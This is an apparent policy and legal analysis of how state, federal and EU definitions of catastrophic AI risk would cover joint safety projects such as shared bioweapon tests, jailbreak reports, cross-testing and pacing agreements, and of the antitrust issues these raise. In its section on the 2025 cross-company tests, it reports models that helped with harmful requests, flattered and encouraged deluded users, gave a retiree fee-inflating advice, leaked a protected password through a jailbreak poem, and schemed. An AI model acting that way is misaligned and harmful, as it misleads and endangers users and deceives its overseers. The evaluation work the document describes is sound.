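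A definition of harm does not permit any work without added words that connect the work to the harm. This test therefore treats each definition as if Congress had adopted it and allowed competing developers to "manage, assess, and mitigate" the harm it describes. Those verbs come from the definition of a frontier AI framework in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). For the Schiff–Banks bill, the test instead uses the bill's own list of purposes and its rule that any other purpose must be insubstantial. The test also assumes that the models are large enough to meet every computing threshold, except where noted.

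The definition determines only what the companies may work on. If Anthropic and Google meet to discuss nerve agents, they might compare test questions, or they might agree that neither will release a new model before March. Both conversations concern a harm that every definition covers, but the second carries far more antitrust risk.

### A shared test for biological-weapons help

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each employ virologists to write questions that test whether a model can help someone make or release a pathogen. The companies pool their questions, and each runs the combined test on its own models.

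Every definition would cover this project, although some of the test questions raise doubts. A useful test includes easy questions, because without them the companies cannot see where a model's ability stops. Their answers are in textbooks, so a lawyer who checked the test question by question would find that much of it concerned public information. It makes more sense to judge the test as a whole. SB 53 supports this reading because it allows developers to set "multiple-tiered thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, and the lower tiers need easier questions.

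According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators merged a separate term, "dangerous capabilities", into SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The separate term might have suited a joint test better, because the companies must now link a test result to more than 50 deaths. They should be able to do that easily for a contagious virus, but they could not for a poison that could kill one family.

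The test fits the first RAISE text less well, because an attack by a person counts as critical harm there only if it is a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the companies are running the test partly to learn whether it is. A permission to "assess" critical harm should cover a test that might find none, but a cautious lawyer would want that written into the statute.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) counts help with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available". If the companies published the test's answers along with the questions, the same help from a model might no longer count under the FRONTIER bill. The companies have better reasons than this to keep the answers secret.

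The companies would also want some harmless questions, for example about vaccines, to check that their safeguards do not make a model refuse all biology questions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) encourages such precision, for example reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, a few harmless questions would be an insubstantial part of the project, but a large set would start to look like a joint test of product quality.

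SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output", so it excludes specialized protein-design models of any size. The Schiff–Banks bill does not exclude such models.

Pooling questions reveals little about the companies' products or plans, so it carries little antitrust risk. The risk would grow if the companies also agreed on a pass mark and promised to hold back any model that missed it.

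### Misuse patterns and jailbreaks

Developers could warn each other about jailbreaks and misuse patterns, such as a user opening 20 accounts and using each to request one piece of a malware program.

Misuse patterns are easier to sort because each concerns a specific subject. Reports about people seeking help with a nerve agent fall within all six definitions. The definitions differ on reports about malware, as described above. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also requires "precise instructions" for the attack, so a report about users who got only general advice on choosing a target might not qualify. Reports about romance scams fall outside every American definition, however many people lose their savings, because people run the scams and no weapon is involved, though SB 1047's category of comparable harms might conceivably apply to fraud on an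 enormous scale.

A jailbreak prompt that makes a model explain nerve agents may also make it write insults. A company that found the prompt while testing for insults would first have to try it on weapons questions, which might take an engineer an hour. If the prompt worked, the report would qualify under every definition. This should be true even if the prompt is already on a public forum, because SB 53's exclusion for public information applies to what the model outputs, not what the user enters.

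Under the Code, the engineer may not need to spend that hour on the check, because the Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a potential source of systemic risk. The Schiff–Banks bill covers a model's vulnerability to unauthorized "use", which could describe a jailbreak that breaks the terms of service. But under the bill, the vulnerability must also either create a substantial risk of another listed harm or benefit a hostile state, so the engineer would usually still need to run the check.

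The companies can keep the antitrust risk low by describing the trick and leaving out the customer's identity and what the customer pays, when the warning does not need them. These details are harder to leave out of warnings about a group of accounts.

### Testing each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI ran their exercise in June and early July 2025. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used access that any software developer can buy, but each relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the other's tests. They exchanged results before publishing them in August.

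Anthropic used an AI agent built on Claude to play a user and lead the tested model into difficult situations. Bowman and colleagues based the misuse scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude graded these without seeing which model had taken part, except where a model gave its own name. No model from either company was "egregiously misaligned", and o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning they agreed with the user and gave praise too readily.

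OpenAI tested whether Claude followed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided inventing facts or scheming, which includes deceiving the people in charge of it. Claude did very well on instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. It declined to answer up to 70 percent of the factual questions, which reduced its errors but also its usefulness. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed the least.

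These results are not a ranking of the two companies. Anthropic's scores depended heavily on 250 starting prompts that it called "fairly arbitrary", and it could not include tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. OpenAI had built some of its tests around the weaknesses of its own models. It had also launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. The exercise is better evidence that outsiders think of different tests. OpenAI found it valuable that Anthropic had tried unusual situations, such as a model that discovers wrongdoing and decides on its own to alert journalists.

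Whether a repeat of the exercise would fall within a definition depends on what the companies test for. In Anthropic's simulations, models helped with requests that the definitions treat very differently:

- Shopping for nuclear materials: all six definitions cover nuclear weapons, although finding a seller on the dark web may not be "expert-level" help under SB 53.
- Planning a terrorist attack on a sporting event with ordinary explosives: only SB 1047's category of comparable harms or the EU Act's "public security" could apply.
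- Planning an attack on a dam: SB 1047 and the EU Act could apply again. The Schiff–Banks bill covers damage to critical infrastructure, but a court would have to decide whether a model that only gave advice had "caused" it.
- Developing spyware: this may be an "offensive cyber weapon" under the Schiff–Banks bill. The FRONTIER bill also covers cyber weapons, but spyware usually steals information and would rarely kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.
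- Buying fentanyl or stolen identities, or making methamphetamine: no American definition fits. The EU Act probably does not either, since people managed all of this without advanced AI.

OpenAI's tests for scheming fit most of the definitions, because a model that deceives its developer may be evading control. Its tests for invented facts don't fit most of them, because none of the American texts covers harms like the embarrassment of a lawyer who relies on a court case a chatbot invented. The Code, however, lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among its potential sources of systemic risk. It also suggests analysing the capabilities of other models on the market, so a developer that tests a rival's public chatbot is following that suggestion.

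The full exercise would therefore fall partly within each definition. This matters most under the Schiff–Banks bill, because invented facts were one of OpenAI's four subjects, and a quarter of the subjects would be hard to call insubstantial. The companies could divide the work into two agreements, one for weapons and loss of control and another for everything else, and rely on ordinary antitrust law for the second. OpenAI also thought that more standard testing software would make future exercises easier. Such software would be hard to divide between the agreements, because the same program can run both weapons tests and tests for invented facts.

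The companies probably didn't need an exemption to test public models, so a definition would matter more if they repeated the tests on unreleased ones.

### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it instead of its answers. For example, if they could recognize the internal pattern that accompanies a lie, they could catch a model that hides its abilities during a safety test.

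Companies could reasonably argue that a joint project to build such a lie detector fits most of the definitions. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill, they would say they were trying to stop models from evading control, and they would also have to explain how the evasion could cause mass harm. The Schiff–Banks bill makes this easier, since "deceptive" or "evasive" activity that substantially reduces oversight is enough. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text have no separate category for loss of control, so the companies would have to name a serious crime that a deceptive model might commit, such as shutting down a hospital's computers.

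Much interpretability research is more basic than this. A team might spend a year finding out how a model stores the capitals of countries, in the hope that the method will later work on deception. The American definitions don't mention methods, and a study of capital cities has only a distant connection to a risk of 50 deaths. The companies could reply that nobody can assess a deceptive model without first understanding an ordinary one. This may well be true, but the argument is too broad, because the same knowledge might also help them make models faster and cheaper.

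The words "substantially reduce" cause a separate difficulty in the Schiff–Banks bill. A model must have the potential to reduce people's ability to oversee or evaluate it, but it is odd to say a model reduces an understanding nobody had. A generous court might still compare each new model with the last and find that oversight had become harder.

The Code covers basic research best. It lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a potential source of systemic risk, so a project to make models easier to understand fits without being tied to a scenario involving deception or hospitals.

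Each company can try a shared method on its own model and report whether it worked, so this work does not require the companies to open their models to each other. Research on a rival's model would normally require its weights, which developers are unlikely to share. Publishing the method would reduce the antitrust risk further, because startups and universities could use it too.

### A training method that also improves sales

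Some research makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Businesses want a chatbot that keeps to their rules when a user tries to talk it out of them, so developers train models to put the developer's policies first, the business customer's rules second and the user's requests last. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to protect a secret password. The user asked for a poem whose first letters would spell it, and added that the password was not "mushroom". Claude Opus 4 instead offered a poem that spelled "mushroom". A bank would pay for that kind of reliability, which also makes some jailbreaks harder.

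Suppose OpenAI and Google develop a better way to train this ability. The American definitions do not mention unreliable models. The closest phrase in SB 53 is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but a model that misreads a request and deletes the wrong files has made a mistake rather than evaded control. A project aimed at models that ignore an order to stop would fit that phrase better. The Code is broader, since its sources of systemic risk include "misalignment with human intent" and "lack of performance reliability". Loss of control, one of its four specified risks, may arise from such misalignment.

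More obedient models are not always safer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave harmful help in Anthropic's tests partly because they followed instructions that encouraged it. In another simulation, a financial professional told GPT-4.1 to advise a 68-year-old retired widow who was worried about risk. The model recommended putting 55 percent of her money into shares, including leveraged funds and cryptocurrency, and calculated that this would roughly triple the fees. Better training could make such advice more common if it increased obedience to the customer's instructions more than to the developer's policies. The companies would need evidence of the overall effect before they could claim to be reducing a catastrophic risk.

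Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the project would probably fail even with that evidence, because higher sales would be a substantial part of its purpose. The other five definitions contain no purpose test, so the result would depend on the wording of the provision that used them. The companies could at least argue that the project qualified if Congress allowed joint work "for the purpose of" mitigating catastrophic risk, but not if it wrote "solely for the purpose of".

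This project may be easier to justify under antitrust law than under the definitions, because courts applying the rule of reason count a better product in its favour. The companies would still have to avoid agreeing on prices for the improved models or promising not to develop competing methods.

### Protecting children and users at risk of self-harm

Developers could agree on the warning signs that a user is considering suicide, share a tool that detects them, or build a common system for checking ages. Anthropic's tests suggest that companies share some of these problems. Every model tested sometimes encouraged simulated users who appeared to have delusions. The models typically disagreed at first and suggested getting help, then became more encouraging after a few turns. When a simulated cancer patient accused an oncologist of deliberate poisoning, o3 gave detailed advice on collecting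 evidence and never raised the possibility of paranoia.

The single-incident rule and short list of crimes in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER bill exclude this work. It also fits none of the six risks in the Schiff–Banks bill.

The older American definitions are harder to rule out. Intentionally helping somebody to commit suicide is generally a crime in California and New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first RAISE text, covers any conduct by an unsupervised model that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. It also lets separate deaths add up, so if chatbots might contribute to 100 suicides, developers could argue that a shared safeguard would prevent critical harm. A court might answer that the model does not act with "no meaningful human intervention", because the user takes part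 in every conversation. SB 1047 requires only that the model act with "limited" human oversight, which makes the argument a little easier, but it would still require mass casualties.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as wider than New York's definition of critical harm. It is wider in some respects, but not for suicides spread over many conversations. Neither version of New York's law would cover a shared age check that only kept children away from upsetting content.

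In Europe, the companies would have to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Anthropic found the encouragement of delusions "especially common" in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, which it called higher-end models, and this gives the companies some support. But the other models did it too, and six models are too few to establish a pattern. The Code also gives child sexual abuse material as an example of a possible systemic risk. A joint project against it might still fail the test, since much smaller image generators can produce it.

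A shared detection tool would leave each company free to build a safer product than its rivals, so it should raise few antitrust concerns. An agreement to exclude everyone under 18 would raise more, because teenagers who wanted a chatbot could not turn to a competitor. Parents might prefer that result, but a legislature could impose it without an agreement between companies.

### A pacing agreement

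Suppose three developers agree not to release a model that gives expert-level help with nerve agents until their safeguards pass an agreed test. Every definition covers this subject, because each describes a harm and none limits how companies may prevent it. Under the Code, each company is expected to make a similar decision on its own and must keep adding safeguards until the risks are acceptable, as CSET explains.

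A general pause, in which the developers stopped all large training runs for six months, is harder to fit within the definitions because they would first have to say what harm they feared. SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material", and it is difficult to foresee what an untrained model will do. The Code is more flexible because its precautionary principle directs developers to consider how quickly models have been improving and where the trend leads. The Schiff–Banks bill requires only a "potential" for harm, but the companies' notice must describe a "specific" risk. They could write that their next models might improve other AI systems without human help and then find new ways to attack power grids, but a general statement that AI might become dangerous would not be enough.

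The definitions also tie the harm to different developer activities. SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill refer to "development, storage, use, or deployment", which plainly includes training. The first RAISE text refers only to "use, storage, or release". Under that text, the companies could still justify a pause in training because it would prevent a later release. If they were worried about an accident during training, they would have to argue that training a model counts as using it.

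The EU Act's computing threshold is a tenth of California's. An agreement to stop training models that fall between the two thresholds could therefore concern systemic risk in Europe but no frontier model in California.

None of this makes the agreement lawful. Only the U.S. Senate bill exempts such delays, and it sets conditions. If Congress adopted one of the other definitions, it would have to write its own rules on how long a pause may last, whether the companies must try something less restrictive first, and who checks compliance.

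### Results

The table shows whether the subject of each project falls within the definition. It does not show whether the conduct would be lawful.

| Project | SB 1047 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | First RAISE text | EU Act and Code | FRONTIER bill | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse and jailbreak reports | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
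| Testing each other's models, as in 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Only if divided |
| Interpretability: lie detector | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Interpretability: basic research | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training method that improves sales | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |
| Safeguards for children and self-harm | Arguable for suicides | No | Arguable for suicides | Sometimes | No | No |
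| Pause tied to nerve agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General pause in training | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | If the notice names a specific risk |

Only the biological-weapons test and the pause tied to nerve agents meet every definition. Every project meets at least one of the six, but safeguards for children and for users at risk of self-harm meet the fewest, since neither the current state laws nor the two federal bills would cover them. Whether the other projects qualify depends on the wording of each definition.

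The list of routes affects the results much more than the casualty figures do. Raising SB 53's threshold from 50 victims to 100 would not change any answer in its column, because a project against nerve agents would still pass and one against invented facts would still fail. If California added cyberattacks that people direct with a model's help to the list, developers could exchange many more misuse reports. An express reference to human oversight, like the one in the Schiff–Banks bill, would make the lie detector fit the definition more clearly.

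Whether research with several uses qualifies depends on wording outside the definition of harm. Congress could adopt SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk unchanged and still include most interpretability research by covering work "relating to" that risk, or exclude most of it by covering only work done "solely to reduce" the risk.

The definitions also do not distinguish projects by how much they threaten competition. They classify the biological-weapons test, which leaves every company free to sell what it likes, the same way as an agreement to keep products off the market.

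## The weight of these definitions in competition law

Congress has not attached an antitrust exemption to any of these definitions. If rivals relied on one of the definitions today and a customer sued them, a court would apply existing competition law, under which a definition of harm carries little weight.

### State-action immunity

California and New York can sometimes replace competition with their own regulation, although they cannot repeal the Sherman Act. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin producer challenged a Californian programme that limited raisin sales to keep prices up. The Supreme Court upheld the programme because the Sherman Act restrains private companies, not states. The Court added that a state could not protect companies merely by authorizing them to violate the Act.

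In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court set two conditions for this immunity when private companies claim it. The state must clearly express a policy of displacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. California required wine wholesalers to follow price schedules that private companies filed with the state. The policy was clear, but no official set the prices or checked whether they were reasonable, so the arrangement had no immunity.

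*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) extended the second condition to some state agencies. Most members of a state dental board were practising dentists, and the board told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. The Court required supervision because the board's members competed in the market they regulated. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to reject or change it, and not compete in the market.

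SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not meet the first condition. Less competition must at least be the ordinary result of what a state's law authorizes, though the law need not order the joint conduct. Both Acts require each developer to write its own framework, which ordinarily produces several different frameworks. Encouraging good practice is not a policy of replacing competition, so the reference to "industry-consensus best practices" is not enough, although it is the basis of the best argument for immunity.

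They do not meet the second condition either. California's Attorney General can penalize a developer for breaking its framework, and New York's new office can make rules, but neither is responsible for approving agreements between developers. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back their next models until June and each wrote the promise into its framework. If a New York official read both frameworks and raised no objection, the state still would not have supervised the agreement.

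The working groups under SB 813 come closer, because a California agency convenes them and must include engineers from competing companies. If the agency listens to the engineers and then sets the criteria for auditors itself, the decision is the state's. If the engineers effectively make the decision, they are in much the same position as the dentists. In either case, an agreement they reach privately after the meeting has no protection.

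A state could meet both conditions with a different law that lets developers agree on release conditions for models that pose a catastrophic risk, and requires an agency to approve, change or reject each agreement. The definition of catastrophic risk would determine which agreements the agency could consider. The immunity could still apply if the agreements had national effects, since most of the raisins in *Parker* were also shipped out of California. Developers could also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that genuine joint lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act.

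### Public safety as a justification

Without immunity, the companies would have to defend the agreement itself. The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code prohibited engineers from discussing prices with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and make buildings and bridges dangerous.

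The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether price competition made buildings less safe. It held that a court applying the rule of reason considers how a restraint affects competition, and that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". The Court said an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

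The case for a pacing agreement is similar to the engineers' argument, because it claims that competition leads developers to cut back on testing. A legislature's finding that frontier models pose catastrophic risks would help prove the danger. But the Court's ruling against the engineers did not rest on doubt that badly designed bridges are dangerous. The finding would also come from a state, and only Congress can make exceptions to a federal statute. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about college athletes' benefits, the Court repeated that people who want an exemption for a socially valuable restraint should ask Congress.

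Some antitrust lawyers think that the agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all. One of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says that *Professional Engineers* arguably prohibits this, that the agencies lack the expertise, and that they would then be asked to weigh other social goals too. The last concern is fair. If an agency let one group of companies delay a product because the delay would lower the risk of pandemics, another group could ask to delay a product because that would reduce job losses.

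Developers can reply that shared research need not suppress competition. A customer who sues under the rule of reason must first show that the agreement harmed competition. If three developers write test questions together and each decides alone what to do about its scores, the customer would struggle to show harm, and the developers might never need a safety defence. They could also point out that better tests lead to better products, a benefit the rule of reason recognizes. This reply mostly fails once the developers agree to hold back models with bad scores.

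A purpose clause that borrows a definition from one of these laws can still be useful as evidence of why the companies made the agreement. Courts have considered companies' reasons for adopting a restraint since *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918). Good intentions do not make a harmful agreement lawful, but knowing the companies' intentions can help a judge predict its effects.

Judges have reason to scrutinize a stated purpose. Another of the Chamber's experts notes a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the association's electrical code. Although the association's purpose was genuine and many governments adopted its code as law, the Supreme Court refused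 to protect Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, from liability.

### The research-venture statute

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more practical help. Congress passed it for joint research in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. It covers ventures formed to run experiments, do theoretical analysis, test prototypes, or collect and exchange research information. Felstead thinks well-drafted AI safety projects could qualify.

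The Act gives a qualifying venture two protections. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, even if the companies never notified the government about it. If they did, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times its losses. Both protections also apply to claims under similar state laws.

To notify, the companies write to the Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. They name the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a general description. The companies must also report new members within 90 days. They do not need approval and can begin work before they file.

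The Act excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research does not reasonably require. It also excludes most agreements that restrict how members sell their own products or what other research they do. A pacing agreement could therefore fall outside the Act on two grounds, because delaying a release restricts sales and pausing training restricts research.

In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other developer would presumably have to consent to its help, so there would be an agreement. The Act might cover the joint research that followed, but it would not cover the promise to stop competing.

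One of the Chamber's experts suggests using a standards body to address AI safety within existing law. Under the Act, such a body can limit the damages it would owe by notifying the government, but this does not limit the damages that the companies taking part would owe.

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow limits on output if companies can show that the limits are linked to reducing risk. The process would be public, time-limited and open to review, and companies could use it only after a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. A definition like SB 53's would then have legal force in competition law, because it could determine which capabilities count as a trigger.

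### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sign an agreement on March 1 to build the shared biological test described earlier. They write that its purpose is to assess "catastrophic risk", as section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code defines it, and they notify both agencies by May 30.

Two years later, a drug company claims that the companies used the venture to coordinate delays, and that it lost $20 million while waiting for better models. If the drug company won on conduct that the notification covered, it would recover $20 million plus interest and costs, instead of $60 million plus costs. The court would have to consider the effects of the covered research before condemning it. The companies in the venture could use their purpose clause to show that they had set out to study weapons rather than to manage release dates.

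The reference to SB 53 has little effect on this result. The federal Act applies because the companies run experiments and exchange research, and it would also apply to a joint study of battery life. The companies could have described the test in their own words and received the same protection.

The borrowed definition could even reduce the protection, because the limit on damages applies only to conduct within the scope of the notification. Suppose the virologists add questions about a poison that could kill one family. The questions would help test a model's knowledge of toxicology, but a plaintiff could argue that they do not concern a risk of more than 50 deaths and ask for triple damages on that part of the work. A careful lawyer would describe the activity broadly, for example as "designing and running tests of AI models' knowledge of biology and toxicology", and mention SB 53 only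 as one of the reasons for it.

Notification also does not make the venture lawful. The Department of Justice could still sue to stop it, and the companies could lose under the rule of reason. If they later promised each other not to release any model that failed the test, the promise would fall outside the Act, and a plaintiff could ask for per se treatment and triple damages.

### What the agencies have said

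The closest thing to official guidance on joint AI safety work is about cybersecurity. In their 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to companies warning each other about attacks. Bill Baer, then head of the department's Antitrust Division, called allowing such warnings "an antitrust no-brainer" as long as companies did not discuss matters such as prices and output.

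The 2014 statement contains a small precedent for borrowing a definition. To explain what a cybersecurity threat is, the agencies quoted a bill the Obama administration had proposed in 2011. They could quote SB 53 in the same way, since guidance can use any wording that makes it clearer. But the agencies relied little on the definition of a threat and mainly on the kind of information that companies exchange. For example, a rival can't learn anything about next year's prices from the digital fingerprint of a computer virus.

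That reasoning covers a report of a jailbreak better than a warning about a new model. The agencies relied on a 2000 letter in which the Justice Department cleared an exchange of security information run by the Electric Power Research Institute. The institute had agreed to exclude discussion of prices, purchasing and "future product innovation". If Google warned OpenAI that one of Google's own unreleased models could design a pathogen, the warning would involve future product innovation, even though its subject was plainly a catastrophic risk.

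The agencies' general 2000 guidelines on collaboration would have helped more with research. They included "safety zones" for ventures that the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar work. To qualify, a venture of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have had to identify three more developers at a comparable level.

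The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. When they opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, Ferguson said the withdrawal had been "entirely out of spite and resentment", according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*. The agencies asked about data sharing and algorithmic pricing, among other subjects, and took comments until April 24. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the revision was still in progress in July, and the agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines since.

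Companies that want an answer about a specific project can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter, in which the Division states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. According to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026), the Division wrote more than 150 of these letters between 1991 and 2021, then stopped, and restarted the programme on July 8, 2026. It used to answer within three to six months but now has fewer staff.

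A researcher who finds a jailbreak cannot wait that long, so the companies would have to ask about a system for sharing jailbreaks before they needed it. CyberPoint did this in 2014 with TruSTAR, a platform on which members anonymously report cyberattacks. The Department of Justice said it would not challenge the platform. Before using TruSTAR, members had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information.

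The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010) sets out several limits on a letter. It covers only the companies that asked for it, so if Meta joined the project later, it could not rely on the letter. The companies have to disclose all relevant documents, and the Division makes the request public unless they show a good reason for delay. The Division can also change its mind after promising not to sue, but it says it has never then brought a criminal case against companies that disclosed everything at the start.

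Agency guidance does not bind a customer who sues, although Mondaq notes that it can persuade courts in private and state cases. The same would be true of a definition from SB 53 if the agencies adopted it in their guidance.

### The dispute over a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass safety checks before further development or release. The companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight reports that Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support, possibly including "waivers of antitrust restrictions". According to The Indian Express, he asked for a "narrow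 waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Ferguson responded three days later at Georgetown University. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together would protect them from new competitors.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, was more open. He suggested on September 17 that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and said the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier developer but said none had asked. By October 7, Koenig was reporting that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad" exemption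 for a coordinated slowdown.

Two enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, argued that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on security.

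AI companies disagreed about the waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one and compared his company's safety talks with rivals to airlines helping each other with safety, NDTV Profit reports. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for AI. Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome because Cohere competes with the companies that would coordinate, and Amodei has one too.

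Other critics doubted the companies' motives or their need for help. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argued that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help.

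Much of this dispute comes from treating conversations and pacing agreements as the same thing. Kanter and Lehane are persuasive about conversations, because sharing a jailbreak or a test method carries little antitrust risk if the companies are careful. They do not show that rivals may jointly limit how much computing power they use. Khan's point about defective products does not solve this problem either, since the laws on such products mostly deal with one company at a time, and often after the harm. Amodei has a better case for a waiver on pacing, but a waiver for "safety conversations" would not cover pacing agreements.

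The agencies also could not grant everything he wants, because customers could still claim triple damages unless Congress changed the law. Congress would then have to define what the waiver covered, as Schiff and Banks have done in their bill. The agencies may not welcome closer cooperation in the meantime. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies that copy their models. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the Antitrust Division's acting head would not comment on the case that month but said that his team monitored this area.

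### The European exemptions

European law leaves more room for a safety justification. Article 101(3) can exempt agreements that promote "technical or economic progress", and the European Commission has sometimes accepted benefits to society under it. The engineers in the American case had no comparable way to rely on a public benefit. In 1999 the Commission allowed manufacturers with most of the European market to agree to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. Buyers would pay more at first but save electricity, and everyone would benefit from less pollution.

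Developers could cite the washing machine decision, since a pacing agreement would also take a harmful type of product off the market. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk would help them show that the European Union considers the agreement's aim important. But washing machine owners could see the savings on their bills, while customers who waited for a better AI model would get only a lower chance of disaster. The companies would have to prove that this is a fair share of the benefit, and they would need some estimate of how much the delay reduces the risk.

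Developers would also have to prove that the agreement is necessary, and the AI Act could make this harder because Article 55 already requires each developer to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say, in their chapter on sustainability, that an agreement is generally unnecessary where the law already requires companies to reach the same goal. Developers would need evidence that competition prevents them from doing enough individually. Even with that evidence, a pause by all the leading developers might fail, because Article 101(3) does not exempt agreements that allow companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

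The European Union's block exemption for research, Regulation 2023/1066, automatically covers agreements that meet its conditions. All members must have access to the final results, and competitors can normally have a combined market share of no more than 25 percent when they sign. Two small European developers could probably use it for a shared biological test. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would probably exceed the limit and would then have to assess their agreement themselves under Article 101(3). The exemption is also unavailable if the members agree to limit output or sales, or to give up independent research in unrelated fields. None of these conditions depends on whether the research concerns a systemic risk.

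Companies that are unsure can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter. Under its 2022 notice, the question must be new or unresolved, and the Commission considers whether an answer would serve the interests of the European Union. A joint test of unreleased models might qualify, and the companies could cite the AI Act to show why the test matters. They would need a real plan, because the Commission does not answer hypothetical questions. National courts and competition authorities could take the letter into account but would not have to follow it.

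## How the definitions could distort joint safety work

If Congress, the antitrust agencies or a group of companies borrowed a harm definition to limit joint work, the wording would also influence which projects companies proposed. They would most likely borrow SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk", because it is already in force in California and both New York and the FRONTIER bill copy most of it. There are good reasons to borrow it, but it could also misdirect joint safety work in at least six ways.

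### The case for borrowing

Without a statutory definition, companies would probably write their own. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI drew up a private list of dangers, a court would have reason to ask whether they had chosen it to suit their products. California's legislators wrote the definition in SB 53 for a purpose unrelated to antitrust, and no company can change it before a meeting. The definition also resembles the way people in the field use the term. Felstead describes "catastrophic risk" as a common label for help with cyberattacks and weapons, loss of human oversight, jailbreaks and unauthorized access, among other things, and SB 53 covers part of that list.

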